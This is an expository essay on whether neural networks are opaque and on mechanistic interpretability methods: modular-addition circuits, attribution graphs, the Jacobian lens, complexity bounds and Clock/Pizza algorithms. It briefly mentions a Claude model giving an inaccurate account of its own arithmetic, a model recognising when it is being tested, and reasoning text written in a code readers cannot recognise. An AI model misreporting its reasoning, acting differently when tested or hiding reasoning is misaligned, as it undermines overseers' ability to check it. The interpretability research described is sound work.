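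Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), sorts models by how people can inspect them. A model is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which requires it to be small and linear. A large linear model is still intelligible, because a person can inspect it part by part. Deep networks are neither. Søgaard objects to using linearity as a criterion. Suppose a small Naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability that a review is positive, and a rule then outputs "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is nonlinear, so the model is unintelligible by this criterion, yet anyone can understand it. Zerilli's own classification also conflicts with the criterion, since it counts random forests as intelligible although they are nonlinear.

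However, Zerilli has a further category, tractability, that Søgaard does not discuss. A system is tractable if it consists entirely of definite operations that can be calculated, and he holds that every technical system is, including the largest network. Søgaard's printout shows that networks are tractable, but for Zerilli it does not explain how a network reaches its decisions, because it doesn't show what the individual parts contribute. He draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who wrote in 1977 about phenomena that arise from many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a network is like that, the printout is already the shortest possible explanation, and it is useless to a human reader.

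### Whether a printout counts as access

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) go further than Søgaard and argue, in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, that people already understand networks. We know how they work, the paper argues, because we designed and built them, and we know what function we are asking them to approximate. The authors ask why, if we understand one unit, we would not understand thousands. They regard talk of black boxes as a blunder that helps to sell AI.

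A computer scientist who blogs as kripken (2026) replied that units in combination can do what no single unit can, as in the small example of XOR. In kripken's view, people know a network's goal and its arithmetic but not the algorithm in between. He illustrates this with an ordinary chess program. Someone trying to beat it for money would benefit from knowing that it looks only three moves ahead and so misses any threat that takes four. That fact is in the source code, but someone who has the code must still find it.

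So a printout gives designers access to the activations, but not necessarily to what they represent. This problem is separate from size. Without its labels, Søgaard's tree would output 1 when exactly one of two properties, A and B, is present. A reader could follow the tree but could not tell from it that A means red and B means box. His test of instrumentality does not cover this case, because the compound variable he adds, mass, already has a name and a meaning.

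Florian Boge introduced the term "what-opacity", and philosophers who follow him can use this in reply to Søgaard. They want to know what a network has learned about the world, and they cannot learn that from a printout with no labels, even a short one. Søgaard also restricts his paper to the internal workings of networks and sets aside how they model their data, so his results do not directly address what-opacity.

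Labels may be recoverable, though. Someone with the unlabelled tree could test it on red and blue objects of different shapes and soon discover what A and B meant. Designers know what a network's inputs are, such as pixels or tokens, so they can run similar experiments on any unit. The results may be harder to interpret than the tree's, but missing labels alone do not make the computation inaccessible.

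### Networks and doctors

Søgaard also argues that when a network takes over a decision from a human expert, it should be compared with that expert, who is not transparent either. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose past patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, tells her that his breathing is shallow and infrequent when he sleeps, and she diagnoses sleep apnea. He noticed her looking at his eyebrows, so he complains to the National Board of Health that they influenced her.

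The board has no reliable way to find out. Mary may not be aware of any bias, and people's accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong. She may not remember the faces of the patients from whom she picked up the habit. If a network had diagnosed Eric from a photograph and a list of symptoms, the board could obtain every activation and, if the engineers had kept a full record of training, examine that too. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than humans, whose inferences are both too complex to grasp and, without much better brain imaging, inaccessible.

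The comparison is fair, but the activations are only part of the network's advantage. The board's best test would be to give the network the same photograph with thinner eyebrows and see whether the diagnosis changed. This requires no knowledge of the network's interior, and it works because the network, unlike Mary, can start again from exactly the same state.

Søgaard writes, "Explanations in terms of billions of neurons are explanations but not useful explanations", and he does not claim that a perfect brain scanner would solve the board's problem. The same must hold for explanations in terms of billions of weights. People get by with explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, such as that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful. Zerilli argues that such explanations are often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided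 that they track the system's behaviour. They may satisfy Eric, but a designer who wants to know what computation the network has learned needs more.

### Too large or inaccessible

A patient who wants an explanation today cannot get one from a 98-million-page printout, so it makes no difference to that patient whether the network is inaccessible or merely too large. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes opacity that an expert can overcome from "deep opacity", which not even an expert can remove. Opacity caused by size could be either kind, depending on the expert's tools and whether a shorter description exists.

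Nobody needs to read a full printout of a network's computation to answer a particular question, and computers can search it. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, separate fundamental opacity from contingent opacity and treat the opacity of machine learning in particle physics as contingent. The demon of their title is an imagined being with unlimited powers of calculation, for whom size would be no obstacle. However, Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from human limits.

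If Søgaard is right that size is the obstacle, engineers who want to make a large network transparent have to make it smaller or find a smaller substitute that is still faithful to it. Replacing its continuous values with binary ones, or its curves with straight lines, will not be enough. He reports that engineers can remove 19 out of every 20 weights from some networks with only a small loss of performance. In a network with a million weights, that leaves 50,000, about 35 times as many as in the largest network in AlgZoo.

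## The case that the learned computation can be recovered

An explanation can be much shorter than the network it explains, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability leave the network at full size and look for the procedure its weights carry out. They call this reverse engineering, the term for taking apart a machine or a compiled program to learn how it works without the plans.

Researchers expect to find a procedure because a network that has only stored its training examples gives poor answers to new ones, so a network that does well on new inputs must have something more general in its weights. If that general method has parts with definite functions, a researcher can guess what a part does and test the guess by ablation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares this work to biology. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate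 organisms, and biologists have used instruments such as the microscope to learn how those organisms work.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The clearest case so far is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, totals start again from 0 when they reach 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

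The network first turns each number into a list of 128 values, called its embedding. An attention layer then brings information about both numbers to the position where the answer will appear. A layer of 512 ReLU units processes this information, and a final table of weights produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has roughly 226,000 weights, more than twice as many as the compressed image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording considered unintelligible.

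The researchers supplied only the right answers, without a method, and found that the trained network represents numbers as angles. A 12-hour clock illustrates this. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines two angles using identities that students learn in trigonometry:

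cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The cosine of the combined angle is therefore 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and its sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, so the angle is 60 degrees.

The network still has to turn this point into an answer. It gives every candidate answer, with angle C, the score

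cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

A correct candidate scores 1, because the angles cancel and the cosine of 0 is 1. The wrong answer 3 has an angle of 90 degrees, so it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. That is uncomfortably close to 1, and on a clock with 113 hours an answer off by one would score 0.998.

The solution is to do the same calculation again with a hand that turns faster. If each hour is a turn of 150 degrees instead of 30, the hand still points in a different direction for each of the 12 hours, but neighbouring hours are far apart. Adding the scores from the two hands gives the following result for 9 + 5:

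| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees per hour | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 150 degrees per hour | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five hands, which go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as the input goes from 0 to 113. The researchers call these numbers the key frequencies. If all five hands count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

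### The evidence from weights and ablations

The researchers first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embeddings. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any significant degree, and later parts of the network made substantial use of five of them.

They then checked the trigonometry. For the frequency 14, the procedure requires the 512 units to supply cos A cos B and sin A sin B in equal amounts with opposite signs, and the measured amounts were 44.6 and −43.6. Across all five frequencies, the predicted cosines and sines accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the quantities that the final table reads from the units. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the more than 1.4 million scores for all pairs and all candidate answers.

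Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, because a pattern in the weights could be a by-product that has no effect on the answers. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores made the network's performance much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss (a measure of error) by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions in the units' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

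The simplified versions generally did as well as the real network or better, which suggests that most of what the description leaves out is noise. But the description doesn't cover every unit. A single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units, and the researchers replaced only those with formulas, leaving the other 79 unchanged.

This result counts against several arguments for opacity, at least for one network. Lillicrap and Kording wanted a description that would let an engineer write the network's function directly in code, and anyone can program the five cosines without training a network. Søgaard holds that size alone makes a network opaque, but this one has a six-figure number of weights and a description that fits on a page. *AlgZoo*, on the other hand, contains much smaller networks that researchers do not fully understand. So the number of weights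 is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

The analysis also explains some of what happened in training. The network groks after about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly starts to get new pairs right. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it would do at each stage if only the key frequencies remained, and this measure began to improve long before the test results did. They conclude that the network memorised examples for the first 1,400 passes, built the circular procedure between then and about pass 9,400, and lost the memorised answers over the next 4,600. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the case as evidence that interpretability can show how networks learn, as well as how they process information once trained. In Søgaard's terms, the analysis makes the network somewhat less training-opaque, although it doesn't explain why this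 run produced frequencies 14 and 35 rather than others.

Researchers have found similar procedures in other tasks and architectures. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other mathematical operations. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of structure in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time. It also confirms, by changing the weights, that the network depends on this structure. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, so researchers can't assume that two networks trained to add work the same way.

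Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians already knew how to add with angles, so researchers could recognise the network's method without inventing a new concept. Researchers choose such tasks partly because they know what a good solution should look like. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network that solves one simple task with a single circuit, whereas larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks.

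### Earlier work on recurrent networks

Reverse engineering of this kind predates large language models. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak studied recurrent networks, in which the activations at one step help determine those at the next. The state of such a network moves through a space with one dimension per unit. Sussillo and Barak searched this space for fixed points, which are states that stay the same without new input. Near a fixed point, even a nonlinear network behaves almost linearly, so researchers can analyze it there with the well-developed tools for linear systems.

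One of their networks had to store the sign of the most recent pulse on each of three input lines. The network had a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible combinations of signs. A pulse pushed the state from one fixed point to another, where it stayed until the next pulse. A person can understand the network as a memory with eight settings without following any single unit.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive. They found fixed points arranged approximately in a line. Positive words move the network's state one way along the line, negative words move it the other way, and it stays roughly in place between them. Its final position therefore records the balance of positive and negative words. This is almost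 the explanation a person would give for Søgaard's film-review classifier, and the researchers recovered it from a network that had learned the mechanism in training.

### Breaking activations into features

Most units in the adding network worked with a single frequency. A language model's units typically respond to several unrelated things, probably because of superposition. Researchers who want to trace a computation in a language model therefore usually look first for parts that are easier to interpret.

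A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that provides such parts. It takes a list of activations x from the model and computes a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the usual version, training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The other term penalises active features, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses. Suppose two units have activations 3 and 4, and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could represent the activations as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both are exact, so the penalty favours the description with one active feature. Researchers then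 look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name the feature.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but does not show how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer's units, which people usually can't interpret, with features that they often can.

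Anthropic uses a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe its features as reading from one layer and contributing to the output of that layer and all later ones. If y[i] is the real output of the units in layer i and ŷ[i] is the transcoder's version, training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ[i] − y[i]‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a)

The first sum runs over the layers and the second over all the features. a is a feature's activation, ‖W_dec‖ is the overall size of its outgoing weights, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however strong it is. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

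The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The researchers also trained transcoders for a smaller 18-layer model and ran the best one in place of the model's units. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on a test that left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

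### How an attribution graph is built

A substitute that agrees half the time is not good enough to explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a more exact substitute for each prompt, in the following steps:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record what the attention layers did. They hold this fixed, so the substitute moves information between tokens exactly as the original did.
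2. They compare the transcoder's output with that of the original units and add the difference back as "error nodes". The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
3. They draw an arrow from one active feature to another and label it with the activation of the first multiplied by the weight between them. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the next therefore contributes 1. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
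4. They remove the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They name the remaining features by hand and group those that seem to play the same role.

The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. Even after the fourth step, the graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so the diagrams in the published papers are much simpler. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, since a substitute can produce the right output through a different computation. To test it, the researchers change the activations in the original model that correspond to a group of features and compare the effect with what the graph predicts.

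### Dallas and 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". A model could produce this answer by first identifying Texas and then its capital, or by using a stored association between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", and there was also a more direct path from Dallas to the answer.

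Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a stored link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why the model named California's capital.

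The other case is the sum 36 + 59, for which Ameisen and colleagues found several paths working in parallel. Some features added the approximate sizes of the two numbers and gave a total of around 92. Others used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Features near the end of the model combined the two results to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the digit path changed and the path for size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the final digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, though one might have expected an answer ending in 2, the final digit of 6 + 6. The experiments support the claim that size and final digit have separate paths, but the graph isn't accurate enough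 to predict every altered answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had worked out the sum. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in school. The graph showed no such procedure. The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add separately, because doing so helped it predict the right numbers. Designers therefore cannot recover the learned computation just by asking the model, and they would not have known that its reply was wrong without looking inside.

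Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, describe addition in language models differently. They found that models represent numbers partly by their remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100, much as the small transformer represented them as positions on a circle. Their description overlaps with that of Ameisen and colleagues, who do not claim that their own features are the simplest way to divide up the computation. More than one description of the same weights may be useful, which makes it harder to say when researchers have recovered *the* procedure.

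### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The clearest omission is attention. The graphs show what information passed from one token to another but not why the model moved it, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym, and the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected attention, an effect the method could not detect.

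Error nodes account for another part. Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways. Completeness is the share of the important inputs to a graph's nodes that comes from features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only whole paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

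The substitute may also work differently from the model. When the researchers made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more and more in the layers after that. Some of this difference comes from the design of cross-layer features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer version compressed this chain into a single step, which is easier to read but wrong if the original model does go back and forth.

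### Reading intermediate steps as words

A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, does not use a transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to look for directions in a model's activations that make the model likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes the work for general readers.

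The lens measures how much a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the current token and for those that follow. It averages this over a thousand varied prompts:

J[i] = average of ∂h[final] / ∂h[i]

Here h[i] is the list of activations that layer i passes on. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by J[i], then apply the model's usual steps for turning its last layer into token scores, which gives a ranked list of tokens. The averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model output, regardless of what the model is about to output in this particular text.

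They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activations alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this type, each with a random replacement from the same category, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

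The direction for "spider" might already contain a trace of the number 8, in which case the experiment would not reveal an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers compared two swaps, one of the intermediate word and one of the answer. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. In another test, Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers, in the order a person would calculate them.

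About 25 of these words are active at a time, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but they have a large effect on reasoning. The researchers built representations of intermediate concepts by a different method and split each one into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer on 61% of trials, although it held only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the readable part later in the model.

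For some tasks, the model does not use the words. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and was asked about a famous author in that language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the same replacement. Removing the ten strongest words for each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. The removal affected accuracy on mathematical problems much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

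Gurnee and colleagues compare the set of readable directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information people can consciously report, though they take no position on whether models have experiences. Some steps of a model's reasoning have ordinary names, and designers can read them as they happen. But the model seems to produce fluent text mostly with the other 90% of its activations, where the lens is of little use. The lens also misses concepts that need more than one token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. Reading the conclusions a model reaches along the way doesn't yet show designers how it reaches each of them.

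### Selected cases and partial graphs

Critics can accept all of these experiments and still doubt that they tell us much about a typical forward pass, because researchers published the examples that worked. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample", and if a quarter of prompts give insight, most do not. The prompts that work may also have the most human-like solutions, such as a chain from a city to its state. A computation unlike any human solution would produce a graph that nobody could label, so it would not appear in the paper.

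The published cases show that particular mechanisms operate in a particular model, but Lindsey and colleagues do not guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. The adding network is a well-tested case, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that no learned computation can be recovered. It gives little information about what proportion of a large model's computation is recoverable.

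Selection also matters less if the tests could have failed. The researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, and an intervention based on a wrong account of the Dallas prompt would probably not have produced "Sacramento". The tests with the Jacobian lens applied the same intervention to whole sets of prompts and counted the failures. One test exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers in various questions, and the intervention succeeded on only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Outsiders can look for failures too, because Anthropic has released tools for tracing circuits in open models.

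The objection that the graphs are incomplete is harder to answer. If 39% of the influence in a graph runs through error nodes, the missing part might contain only routine details, or it might contain a mechanism that controls the output in rare circumstances. Intervening on the known features can't show which, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases applies to the graphs too.

Some leading researchers have lowered their aims for this sort of reason. Nanda, who did most of the work on the adding network, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda used to hope the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models but no longer does. He thinks identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would still help considerably if other safety techniques filled the gaps.

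In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress with today's models. He cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, had worked better there than more complex methods. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's post about the change, objected that scientists can rarely foresee the uses of their most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work this way.

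The team's decision is about where researchers can do the most good in the next few years, and its members could still think that a complete account of a large model exists. But Nanda has recovered a learned computation about as fully as anyone has, so his loss of confidence in doing the same for large models is stronger evidence than a sceptic's doubts would be.

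## How far architecture determines what a network learns to compute

Reverse engineering is slow even on small networks. Designers would have less of it to do if the architecture they wrote already determined part of what training produces. The XOR and AND networks suggest that it determines very little, since they share a layout but compute different functions. But larger architectures often have built-in constraints that hold whatever the weights are.

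### Symmetries that hold for any weights

A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture. A one-dimensional example is a filter with weights −1 and 1, which subtracts each number in a row from the next one. It turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. Moving the pattern one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, also moves the output one place to the right, to 0, 0, 1, 0, −1.

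This property, translation equivariance, would hold for any other pair of weights, because every position uses the same pair. Real networks have it only approximately, partly because images have edges. Even so, designers know before training starts that if a unit comes to detect eyes in the top left corner, a matching unit will detect them in the bottom right, so one explanation covers both. They can't predict from the architecture whether any unit will detect eyes.

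### What one forward pass can compute

Architecture also limits how hard a problem a network can solve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs its input through 61 layers in sequence, whether the prompt is ten tokens long or ten thousand. A longer prompt adds only parallel work within each layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this kind of limit as a theorem about transformers in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*.

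The theorem uses Boolean circuits, which are idealised wiring diagrams. These are different from the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. Each gate in a threshold circuit counts the 1s among its inputs and outputs 1 if there are at least, or at most, a certain number. Given 110011, a gate for "at most 3" outputs 0, because there are four 1s. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ) and the longest path from input to output stays within a fixed limit however large n becomes.

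Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0 in a single forward pass. Their main assumption is that the number of bits in each of its values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is fairly mild because practical models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than practical models use. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that do not write out intermediate steps within TC0.

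TC0 includes tasks such as multiplying two long numbers, but it seems to exclude problems that need a long chain of steps, each depending on the last. For example, if a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. This result applies to exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might still solve short systems easily.

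The bound loosens when a model writes out intermediate steps, because later forward passes can read what earlier ones wrote. Suppose a model must give the final order of five cups that change places many times. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) discusses a mathematical version of this problem, which is widely conjectured to be outside TC0. If the model writes down the new order after every swap, each pass has only one swap to carry out. The paper proves that a transformer with T intermediate steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can.

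*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, considers transformers whose number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, which gives about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens. These transformers still cannot determine in general whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets, again assuming standard conjectures. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the summary of this result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

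None of these theorems identifies the computation a network has learned, because TC0 contains infinitely many functions and each can be computed in many ways. But designers can use the theorems to work out where to look for part of a long computation. If the conjecture is right that a single pass can't follow the cups through shuffles of any length, a model that can do so has to keep track of them in the text it writes. That text may not be readable, because the model could use a code that no reader would recognise. Designers can also choose an architecture that leaves no such text, such as the looped transformers discussed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), which get their extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly and keep the intermediate results in their activations.

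### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested how much a designer's choices influence which procedure a network learns. They trained many small transformers to add modulo 59, a smaller version of the task that Nanda and colleagues had studied. The attention layer of a transformer normally works out, for each input, how much information to take from each token. The researchers introduced a setting α, the attention rate, and replaced the layer's usual pattern M with

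M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J gives every token the same weight. With α = 1 the network is an ordinary transformer, and with α = 0 its attention is constant. They varied α and the width of the network, trained each one on 80% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers, and kept only the runs that answered all the remaining pairs correctly.

Some of the networks learned the procedure Nanda and colleagues had found, which turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock. Others learned the Pizza, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, half as far from the centre as the rim. The point halfway between 1 and 1 is 1 o'clock. Since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other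 pairs that add up to 2 on the clock. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, the two procedures give a candidate answer with angle C these scores:

Clock: cos(A + B − C)

Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

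| Sum (right answer: 2) | Distance of midpoint from centre | Clock score of right answer | Pizza score of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which lies on every line, so all 12 candidates score 0. No two of the numbers from 0 to 58 are exactly opposite each other, but some nearly are, and the networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. One Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when restricted to a single circle and 91.4% with three.

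The Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLUs can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Both procedures start by placing the numbers on circles, so circles alone do not tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues used two measures that do:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. The responses match in the Pizza but generally not in the Clock. The measure was 99.37% for a typical Pizza network and 33.36% for a typical Clock network.
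- Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's score depends on the gap between the two numbers. It divides the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same gap by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the gap explains nearly all of the variation. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

They also tested the formulas directly on single circles isolated from the Pizza network, where the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

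Networks with a low attention rate tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate the Clock. The boundary between them was quite sharp and moved to higher attention rates as the networks became wider. Attention rate and width are both part of the architecture, so the architecture influenced which algorithm the networks learned, as well as fixing the form of their computation. A designer could have worked out some of this in advance. With constant attention, the later layers receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings. A small change to either embedding therefore has almost the same effect, which rules out the Clock as Zhong and colleagues define it.

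The architecture didn't completely determine which algorithm a network learned. After several tries, the researchers trained a very wide network with ordinary attention that learned the Pizza algorithm. More importantly, most of the networks that solved the task used neither the Clock nor the Pizza. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these procedures for future study.

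### One procedure or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks learn the same algorithm. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and studied each group's inputs before the ReLU. Each unit's input is roughly a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. They proved that if the two waves follow the same statistical pattern, a group can represent the pairs of numbers at this stage only as a disc, as in the Pizza, or as a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps both angles in full, and not as the Clock's circle.

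Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock. In the group of units they examined, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly. In networks with constant or ordinary attention, the two numbers were usually equal or nearly equal. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them or passing them through attention, formed a torus instead. A simple linear projection turns this torus into a disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all of these networks as variations on one design.

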